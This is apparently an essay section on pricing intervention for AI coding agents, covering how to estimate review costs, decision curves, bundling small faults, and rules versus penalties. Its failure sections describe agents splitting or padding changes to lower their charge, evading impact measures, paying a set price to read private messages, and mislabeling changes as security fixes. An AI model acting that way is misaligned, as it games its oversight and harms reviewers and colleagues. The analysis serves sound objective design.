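Logs also omit faults that nobody notices or traces back to the repair. Wang and colleagues, for example, found such failures in an average of 7.8% of patches that had passed SWE-bench. Turning a published rate into a price requires an estimate of the harm each fault does, which varies by project. A 7.8% fault rate adds about 8 minutes to the price of a patch if each fault wastes 100 minutes, and 39 minutes if each wastes 500.

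The opposite mistake is to charge the agent for faults it didn't cause. A server that fails once a month will sometimes fail just after a repair. The charge should cover only the failures beyond those that would have happened if the server had been left alone. The team can estimate these additional failures by holding back a random share of the proposed repairs.

Whoever designs the log decides whose time to count. Reviewers' time is easy to record because they work for the team. The time outside programmers spend adapting to a renamed function won't appear in the log unless someone asks them about it.

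### Asking for a trade-off

Some costs, such as annoyance, are hard to log, but people can say how much of them they would put up with. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, used answers of this kind to judge whether medical prediction models are worth using. A doctor states a threshold probability, *p*ₜ, the lowest probability of disease at which they would treat the patient. This is a break-even point like Horvitz's *p*\*, so the loss from one needless treatment is *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ) times the gain from one needed treatment. This exchange rate makes it possible to subtract false alarms from correct actions:

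net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

TP (true positives) is the number of needed treatments, FP (false positives) is the number of needless ones, and *n* is the number of patients.

The same formula works for repairs. Suppose a maintainer wants a repair whenever a suspected fault has at least a 20% chance of being real. The exchange rate is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so four needless repairs cancel out one needed repair. Out of 1,000 suspected faults, 200 are real. An eager detector flags 300 of them, of which 160 are real, and a cautious one flags 150, of which 120 are real. At this threshold, the eager detector's net benefit is 0.16 − 0.14/4, or 0.125.

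| Threshold | Repair everything | Eager detector | Cautious detector | Leave everything alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.600 | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.125 is equivalent to making 125 needed repairs per 1,000 suspected faults and no needless ones. If a needed repair saves 100 minutes and every repair takes 20 minutes to review, the maintainer's threshold is 20% and each needed repair gains 80 minutes. The total gain is then 125 × 80 = 10,000 minutes. Counting directly gives the same total, since the 160 needed repairs save 16,000 minutes and reviewing all 300 repairs takes 6,000. The threshold already includes review time, so subtracting review time from the net benefit would count it twice.

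A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, which shows how much people can disagree about the price and still choose the same detector. Here the eager detector is best for thresholds between about 6% and 27%, and the cautious one is best from about 27% to 80%. Above 80%, repairing nothing is best. These detectors only answer yes or no. If a model gave probabilities instead, its counts of needed and needless repairs would also change with the threshold.

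The answer depends on who is asked and what kind of fault they have in mind. A manager who never reviews patches may accept ten needless ones for each good one, while the reviewers would accept two. Someone who wants a 20% chance that a repair is needed before fixing a crash might want 90% for a spelling mistake, so it helps to ask about each kind of fault separately. It is also useful to check the percentage by asking how many needless repairs they would accept for each good one, since anyone who means 20% should say four.

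### Reading the price from past choices

Experts who decide which problems to fix are already weighing costs, including some that nobody would think to log. Suppose a project's maintainers fixed 20% of the faults that wasted 20 minutes and 80% of those that wasted 40. They weren't perfectly consistent, so the smallest fault they ever fixed is a poor guide to their price. A common way to allow for inconsistency is to assume that:

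chance of fixing a fault = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s* − *C*)/*T*))

Here *s* is the time the repair would save, *C* is the price, and *T* is larger when the choices are less consistent. The price is the saving at which the experts fix half of the faults, which is 30 minutes in this case.

But the maintainers can choose to leave a fault alone only if they know about it. If they noticed only half of the 20-minute faults but all of the 40-minute ones, then they fixed 40% of the 20-minute faults they knew about, and the price falls to about 25 minutes.

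That figure also includes the maintainers' effort. If they spent 10 of the 25 minutes writing the repair, and an agent can write it for pennies, the objective should charge the agent for only the remaining 15. Some faults may also have gone unfixed for reasons that don't apply to others. LLVM, for example, reserves some minor bugs for beginners, and counting those as too expensive to fix would overstate the price of ordinary repairs.

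### The price hidden in a cap

A manager who doesn't want to name a price can limit the number of repairs instead. The table ranks the repairs available in two weeks by how many minutes each would save. The limit is three repairs a week.

| Rank | Busy week | Quiet week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 50 |
| 2 | 120 | 18 |
| 3 | 60 | 8 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 2 |

In the busy week, the last repair allowed is worth 60 minutes, so the cap works like a price of 60, though any price above 40 and below 60 would select the same three repairs. In the quiet week, the same cap works like a price of only 8.

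If each repair really costs 20 minutes, the cap is wrong in both weeks. It blocks two repairs with a combined net gain of 25 minutes in the busy week and allows two with a combined net loss of 14 minutes in the quiet week. An agent charged 20 minutes per repair would make five repairs in the busy week and one in the quiet week.

A cap makes more sense when reviewers have only an hour a week. A fourth repair in the busy week would then displace one that saves at least 60 minutes, so the high price is correct. But if some repairs take longer to review than others, the manager should cap total review time and rank repairs by the time they save per minute of review. With 40 minutes available, two repairs that each save 40 minutes and take 20 to review are better than one that saves 60 and takes all 40.

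### Instructions instead of a number

Developers also tell models in words how much disruption is acceptable. OpenAI publishes its instructions in a document called the Model Spec. The October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) requires a "scope of autonomy" that the model and the user both understand. The scope covers what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable, how to trade them off, and when to stop and ask. It can include a maximum cost. In one example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London, and the model proposes a $4,000 budget before booking anything.

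The model must stay within the scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, though it can ask for a wider scope. Within the scope, its actions should be proportionate to the goal and disrupt users and other people as little as possible. It should also prefer actions it can easily undo on its own. For example, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead.

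The maximum cost limits spending but doesn't determine what is worth buying. A $3,900 trip and a $2,000 trip both fit the budget. OpenAI counts spending as a side effect to minimize, which favors the cheaper trip, but the model still has to decide how much inconvenience to accept to save $100. Minimizing side effects can't be the whole rule, because the surest way to minimize them is to do nothing. When the trade-off is unclear, the model should ask for clarification when practical, and otherwise make assumptions that would be acceptable in any plausible case.

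OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the guidance on side effects a decision rubric. The rubric gives the model considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well, rather than a single mechanical rule.

OpenAI has since changed who can override this guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. It was previously a root-level principle, which neither users nor developers could override. Infobae also reports that the new version gives clearer guidance on authorization and trade-offs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but reports that, according to Anthropic's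 model Opus, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do.

Letting users set the price makes sense for side effects that affect only them. Someone who doesn't mind losing old emails can say so. But a programmer who tells an agent to ignore side effects may be saving their own time by making more work for a reviewer. Developers' instructions outrank users' instructions, so a company that builds a coding tool on the model could tell the model to count review time and not let programmers remove that charge.

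Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to relying on rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It explains this in *Claude's Constitution*, the current version of which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. Anthropic thinks clear rules make the most sense when errors are severe enough that behavior must be predictable, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. By that standard, a fixed rule is more appropriate for deleting a customer database than for renaming a variable.

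Written guidance can settle whose costs count and who may authorize an exception, which a single number can't do. It's less useful for finding the cutoff. Suppose an agent asked to tidy up some code finds a misspelled function name that five other programs use. Under OpenAI's guidance, the agent should consider the people who maintain those programs. It still has to judge whether a fix that saves 60 minutes justifies 20 minutes of their work.

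A team can put its own number into the instructions, for example by telling the agent that a review takes 20 minutes and that it should skip repairs worth less than that. The experiments with permission to abstain showed that wording can change how often agents act. But that permission also made agents abandon half-finished repairs, so the team would need to check which repairs the agent skips.

### How exact does the price have to be?

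Suppose an agent knows how many minutes each of 100 possible repairs would save, and each repair actually takes 20 minutes. The table shows the total net gain in minutes when the agent uses different prices. In the first case, the savings are spread evenly between 0 and 100 minutes. In the second, most savings are small. They average 20 minutes, and the number of repairs that save at least a given amount halves with every additional 14 minutes.

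| Price the agent uses (minutes) | Net gain, savings evenly spread | Net gain, mostly small savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 3,150 | 607 |
| 20 (correct) | 3,200 | 736 |
| 40 | 3,000 | 541 |
| 80 | 1,400 | 147 |

When the savings are evenly spread, halving the price loses less than 2% of the possible gain and doubling it loses about 6%. As with LookOut's threshold, the loss is small because many of the wrong decisions are about repairs that would gain or lose little. For example, doubling the price to 40 minutes rules out 20 repairs that would have gained an average of 10 minutes each.

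Errors in the price do more harm when most savings are small, because more repairs fall near the cutoff. In that case, halving the price loses 18% of the gain and doubling it loses 26%, while having no price loses all of it. For problems that keep drifting, errors in the price matter even less, because the width of the best band depends on the price's fourth root.

A team that estimates the price of a repair at 20 minutes from its logs and 15 from its maintainers' past choices can use either figure, because if one is right, using the other loses less than 4%. Leaving out a large cost is much worse. If each repair also wastes an hour of outside programmers' time, the true price is 80 minutes. With evenly spread savings, an agent that still charges 20 makes 80 repairs and loses 1,600 minutes overall, while one that charges 80 makes 20 repairs and gains 200. Asking those programmers how much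 time they lose to the changes would improve the estimate more than timing the reviews to the second.

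## When does charging for intervention go wrong?

Even with an accurate price, an agent can leave alone problems it should fix, or make changes it shouldn't. Some of these failures come from how the agent applies the price. Others occur because the price leaves out some costs, or because some acts should be ruled out whatever their price.

### Small problems that add up

Suppose a program has 100 faults that each waste five minutes. A reviewer needs 20 minutes for any submission, plus one minute for each fault it repairs. An agent that considers the faults one at a time finds that each repair would lose 16 minutes, so it makes none. If it repaired all 100 in one submission, it would save 500 minutes and use 120 minutes of review, a net gain of 380. Repairing any six or more faults together would also give a net gain.

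The agent should therefore apply the test to bundles of faults. With costs like these, it can find the best bundle without checking every combination, by including each fault that saves more than the one minute it adds to the review. The bundle is worth fixing if the combined surplus is more than 20 minutes. The agent also has to keep a list of the faults it has left alone, or it won't notice when they become worth fixing together.

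Maintenance engineers plan this way because many of their costs are shared. *Multi-component Maintenance Optimization* (2019) gives examples such as sending out a repair crew, taking machines apart and stopping production. *Branching out* (Koutas and Straub, 2026) uses the cost structure of the 100-fault example, with a fixed cost for each maintenance visit plus a cost for each part replaced. Its method compares the options for all parts together. In simulations of a system with only two parts, the method lowered long-run costs by up to 35% compared with simpler rules, though some of that may come from better use of predictions about when parts will fail.

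People often judge choices separately when they should combine them. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) reports an experiment with real money in which 28% of participants made a pair of choices with worse odds than another pair on offer. Those choices involved risk and had no shared cost, but they show the same habit of looking at one decision at a time.

Small faults can go unrepaired for years as a result. Canonical's *Reasons to celebrate 29th April 2010* (2010) describes user research for Ubuntu, a free operating system, which found that the easiest things to fix often went neglected the longest. Canonical responded with a project to fix 100 "paper cuts" per release. *One Hundred Paper Cuts* defines these as bugs that are trivial to fix and small enough to get used to, but worth fixing for the users' sake. According to Canonical's *Boo-yah!!!* (2010),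 the project fixed 76 in its first release cycle, 102 in its second and 105 by August of its third. These counts don't measure how much the fixes helped, and a target of 100 fixes is also a gross objective.

Bundling also reduces the work of routine changes. Dependabot, a GitHub tool, proposes updates to the outside software that a project uses. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2026) reports that these updates made up 92 of the 578 commits in one Microsoft project. The project had been checking for updates daily, with a separate proposal for each one. It switched to one monthly batch for each type of software, so ten updates could share one review and one test run.

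Bundling makes a fault harder to trace. In *[Internal] Group Dependabot pull requests*, a discussion about the Java library Gson, a contributor notes that if a grouped update breaks something, someone has to find the cause by hand. Grouping also doesn't reduce the work of checking what each update changes. If each of the 100 repairs has a 1% chance of breaking something, the full bundle has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad repair. Five bundles of 20 would each have an 18% chance, and the net gain would still be 300 minutes.

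### Effects too small to notice

An agent can also go wrong by rounding small effects down to zero before adding them up. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that this is a mistake even when nobody could notice the effects. In one of his cases, 1,000 wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and 1,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart. The water will be shared equally among the men, so each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Once 100 people have contributed, the men can't notice the difference one more pint makes. If unnoticeable effects didn't count, nobody would then have a reason to add another pint, even though 900 more would greatly relieve the men's thirst.

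A website can get slower in the same way. If each of 1,000 edits adds a millisecond to the loading time, users won't notice any single edit, but every page will take a second longer.

Small harms should be counted the same way as small benefits. In another of Parfit's cases, a commuter saves some time by driving instead of taking the bus, but delays 1,000 other people by two seconds each. The total delay is about 33 minutes, which may be far more than the driver saves. A repair that saves one team ten minutes but makes 1,000 users wait two seconds longer is also a net loss.

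Parfit makes a similar argument about small probabilities. Suppose nuclear engineers ignored any risk of one in a million or less. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, there would be one about every ten days. The same arithmetic can justify voting. If a vote has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an election that affects 200 million people, its expected benefit is twice the average benefit per person. A net objective gets these cases right if the agent multiplies each effect by its probability and adds up the results before comparing the total with the charge for intervening.

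Adding up the effects correctly is enough in the water case, because each pint does some good whatever other people do. But a five-minute repair loses time unless it shares a review with enough other repairs, which becomes a problem when several agents work separately. Suppose ten agents each know about two of the five-minute faults. An agent that submits its two repairs alone loses 12 minutes, but if all ten submit their repairs together, they gain 60 minutes in total.

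In 1984, Parfit thought that some problems of this kind require people to ask what they do as a group. He withdrew that claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), arguing that each person can predict what the others will do and choose the act with the best expected result. He compared some of these situations to standing on the lower of two peaks, where any step that one person takes alone leads downhill. If each of the ten agents expects the others to do nothing, none of them will act, and their predictions will be correct. A shared list of small faults would give each agent a reason to expect the others to act.

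### Splitting changes and hiding them

An agent can sometimes lower its charge without lowering the real cost. Under a quadratic charge, it can do this by splitting a change into *n* equal parts:

*n* × *k*(*s*/*n*)² = *ks*²/*n*

Here *s* is the size of the whole change and *k* scales the charge, so splitting divides the charge by *n*. The table applies the charge from an earlier example, the square of the number of changed lines divided by 100, to a 100-line rewrite. It assumes a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each submission.

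| Number of parts | Charge to the agent (minutes) | Actual review time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 | 2,000 |

Splitting an action is sometimes a legitimate way to lower its cost. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) studies how to sell a large block of shares. Selling everything at once pushes the price down. Selling in equal packets over time has a lower expected cost because, in the model, part of the fall in price disappears between sales. But the seller takes on more risk, since the market may move before the last packet is sold.

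Splitting an action into smaller ones can lower the charge when the real cost builds up across actions but the charge starts again from zero each time. Zellic's *Price impact is not tracked cumulatively* reports this flaw in Avantis, a trading platform. Avantis gave traders a worse price for larger trades but calculated the price separately for each trade, so a trader could get a better price by splitting an order. Zellic recommended tracking the total across trades.

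The same remedy works for code. If an agent has already changed ten lines, the charge for its next ten should be the charge for 20 lines minus the charge for ten, which is three minutes instead of one. The charge for the full rewrite is then 100 minutes however the agent splits it. The designer still has to decide when the running total of changed lines resets, and an agent that can wait until then can still lower its charge by splitting its changes.

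A fixed charge has the opposite weakness, because an agent can add unnecessary changes to a useful one at no extra charge. Suppose a repair saves 100 minutes and the charge is 20 minutes per submission. The agent adds 40 renames, each of which saves users a tenth of a minute but takes a minute to review. Its score rises from 80 to 84, while the real net gain falls from 80 to 44. Charging 20 minutes per submission plus one minute per change would remove the reason to add the renames and still let the agent bundle worthwhile repairs.

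### When the measure misses the harm

The size of an edit is a poor measure of its effect. Suppose a program deletes backups that are more than 30 days old. Changing "30" to "3" removes one character, so any penalty on edit size will be near its minimum, but the program will delete 27 more days of backups. Comparing the program's behavior before and after the edit would reveal the problem if the test includes backups between 3 and 30 days old.

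*Towards a New Impact Measure* quotes a demanding standard for measures of this kind, which is that an advanced agent should have no clever strategy for evading them. Edit size falls far short of that standard.

Charging for only some of an action's costs can even be worse than charging for none. Suppose an agent can fix a bug in two ways. One takes 20 minutes to review and affects nobody else. The other takes five minutes to review but forces outside programmers to spend an hour updating their own code. An agent with a gross objective has no preference between them, so it may choose the better one. If the objective charges only for review time, the agent will always choose the worse one. Before charging for one cost, a designer should check whether the agent can reduce it by increasing another.

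Penalties that compare the whole world with a baseline cover more side effects but can fail in other ways. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The method that stops an agent from undoing its own work penalizes the robot for the vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door wouldn't reduce the penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it.

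Lindner and colleagues also point out that doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, for example when the agent is driving on a highway. In environments where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, almost everything an agent does moves the world far from the baseline. A large penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, much as some coding models learn to be passive, while a small one may allow serious harm. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the penalty has to reflect whether a change is good or bad as well as how large it is. But the designer then has to specify much of what people value, which these penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

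### A price is not a prohibition

When success is valuable enough, an agent will accept almost any ordinary charge for a slightly better chance of it. Suppose success is worth 1,000,000 minutes and each step to make it more likely carries a charge of 20 minutes. Raising the probability of success from 99.99% to 99.999% is worth 90 minutes, so the agent does it. Raising it again, to 99.9999%, would be worth only nine minutes, so the agent stops. If success were worth a billion minutes, the agent would take four such steps instead of one, each cutting the chance of failure tenfold.

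This is the right decision if the numbers are right. Parfit's nuclear engineers, for example, should spend a great deal to remove a tiny risk. The decision is wrong if the agent has overestimated the value of success, or if the action is one it should never take. If the designer has set the charge for reading a colleague's private messages at 50 minutes, an agent that expects to gain 90 minutes by reading them will do so.

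*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that developers should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. For example, if a developer penalizes unsafe responses instead of forbidding them, a language model may still produce a few if that makes it slightly more helpful. Lowering a penalty can also look like routine tuning, while relaxing a stated limit is a visible change.

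Sometimes no charge per unit of disruption has the same effect as a limit on disruption. Suppose an agent can do nothing, carry out a small plan with a benefit of 4 and a disruption of 5, or carry out a large plan with a benefit of 10 and a disruption of 10. With a limit of 5 on disruption, it chooses the small plan. If it is charged for disruption instead, it chooses the large plan at any charge below 1 per unit and does nothing at any charge above 1. This is a failure only if the limit of 5 is a real requirement. If the charge reflects the real harm, the small plan is never the best choice, so the agent is right not to choose it.

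Ramirez and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories. They required its average predicted probability for one category to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed penalties they tried brought it close to 70%. The weaker ones left it at 50–54%, and the stronger ones pushed it to 75% or more. They also tried a method that raises the penalty during training when the model is below the minimum and lowers it when the model is above. This method reached 70% with 15 of the 20 settings they tried and was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to 70%. A finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked. A model that meets the minimum in training can still fall below it on new data, so it needs checking after release.

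A price can also change how people see a rule. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini studied day-care centers that began fining parents for late pickups. More parents then came late, and the number didn't fall when the fine ended. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues summarize the explanation in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* by saying that the fine turned the extra care into something parents could buy. An instruction that puts a price on reviewers' time could similarly lead a language model to assume that it may use as much of that time as it can justify.

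### Repairs that are owed to someone

We may owe a person a repair even when its cost exceeds its benefit. Suppose a billing agent finds that a company has overcharged a customer by 50 cents, and correcting the error would take a clerk 20 minutes. An agent with a net objective would leave the error alone. Many people would say the company must return the money because it belongs to the customer.

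Moral philosophers disagree about the basis of such duties. According to a review of Parfit's later work in The New York Review of Books, Kantians and contractualists see right and wrong in terms of duties that people owe each other as equals. Consequentialists derive right and wrong from a duty to bring about the best overall results, even if this means failing to fulfil some duties to individuals. On the first view, whether the company has to pay doesn't depend on the size of the gain, though its defenders can still accept that an extreme cost would excuse the company.

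A consequentialist can reply that the calculation was incomplete. A company that keeps every overcharge too small to be worth correcting has little reason to prevent such errors, and customers will trust it less. If the same error affected 10,000 customers, the overcharges total $5,000, and one program could probably refund them all. A consequentialist can also support a general rule of returning money, because companies that judge each case separately tend to judge in their own favor.

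These replies bring the two views closer in practice, but the views can still lead to different decisions about a single customer who will never find out. A designer who thinks the refund is owed should require it directly. Raising the refund's estimated benefit until it passes the test would make the agent's other comparisons less accurate, and a high enough action cost would still outweigh that benefit.

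### Prices, cutoffs, budgets and rules

A designer who wants to limit intervention can use a price, a cutoff set by hand, a budget or a rule. Each prevents some failures and makes others more likely.

| Method | What it helps to prevent | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Price per intervention | Trivial repairs, and cutoffs that no longer fit the costs | Splitting or hiding changes, moving costs to people the price leaves out, and paying to do something unacceptable |
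| Cutoff set by hand | Lowering the estimated cost to get a favored change through | Ignoring small problems that add up, and keeping the same cutoff after costs change |
| Budget for total disruption | Unlimited disruption when the stakes are high | Using up spare budget on trivial repairs, and having none left for an urgent one |
| Rule | Trading a requirement for a large enough gain | Following the rule when breaking it would prevent much greater harm, or applying it too widely |

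Even a mild rule can cause the last problem in the table. For example, permission to leave fixed bugs alone led agents to abandon half-fixed ones. A budget can also hide the problem it was meant to solve. The Microsoft project had allowed Dependabot at most ten open proposals at a time. GitHub calls this limit "a symptom, not a cure", because it delays the many small updates without stopping them.

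Combining the methods can cover some of their weaknesses. Rules can forbid what the agent must never do and require the repairs it owes. The agent can then use a charge for intervention to choose among the remaining bundles, with a budget in case the charge is too low. GitHub's advice combines batches with rules. Routine updates wait for the monthly batch, and Dependabot doesn't propose a new release until it has been public for at least three days, which gives people time to notice if it is broken or malicious. Security fixes skip both delays by default.

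Any exemption gives an agent a reason to make its changes qualify. If a repair agent could decide what counts as a security fix, it could avoid the delays by labeling ordinary changes as security fixes. Dependabot cannot decide this, because its security updates start only when someone discloses a vulnerability that has a fix.
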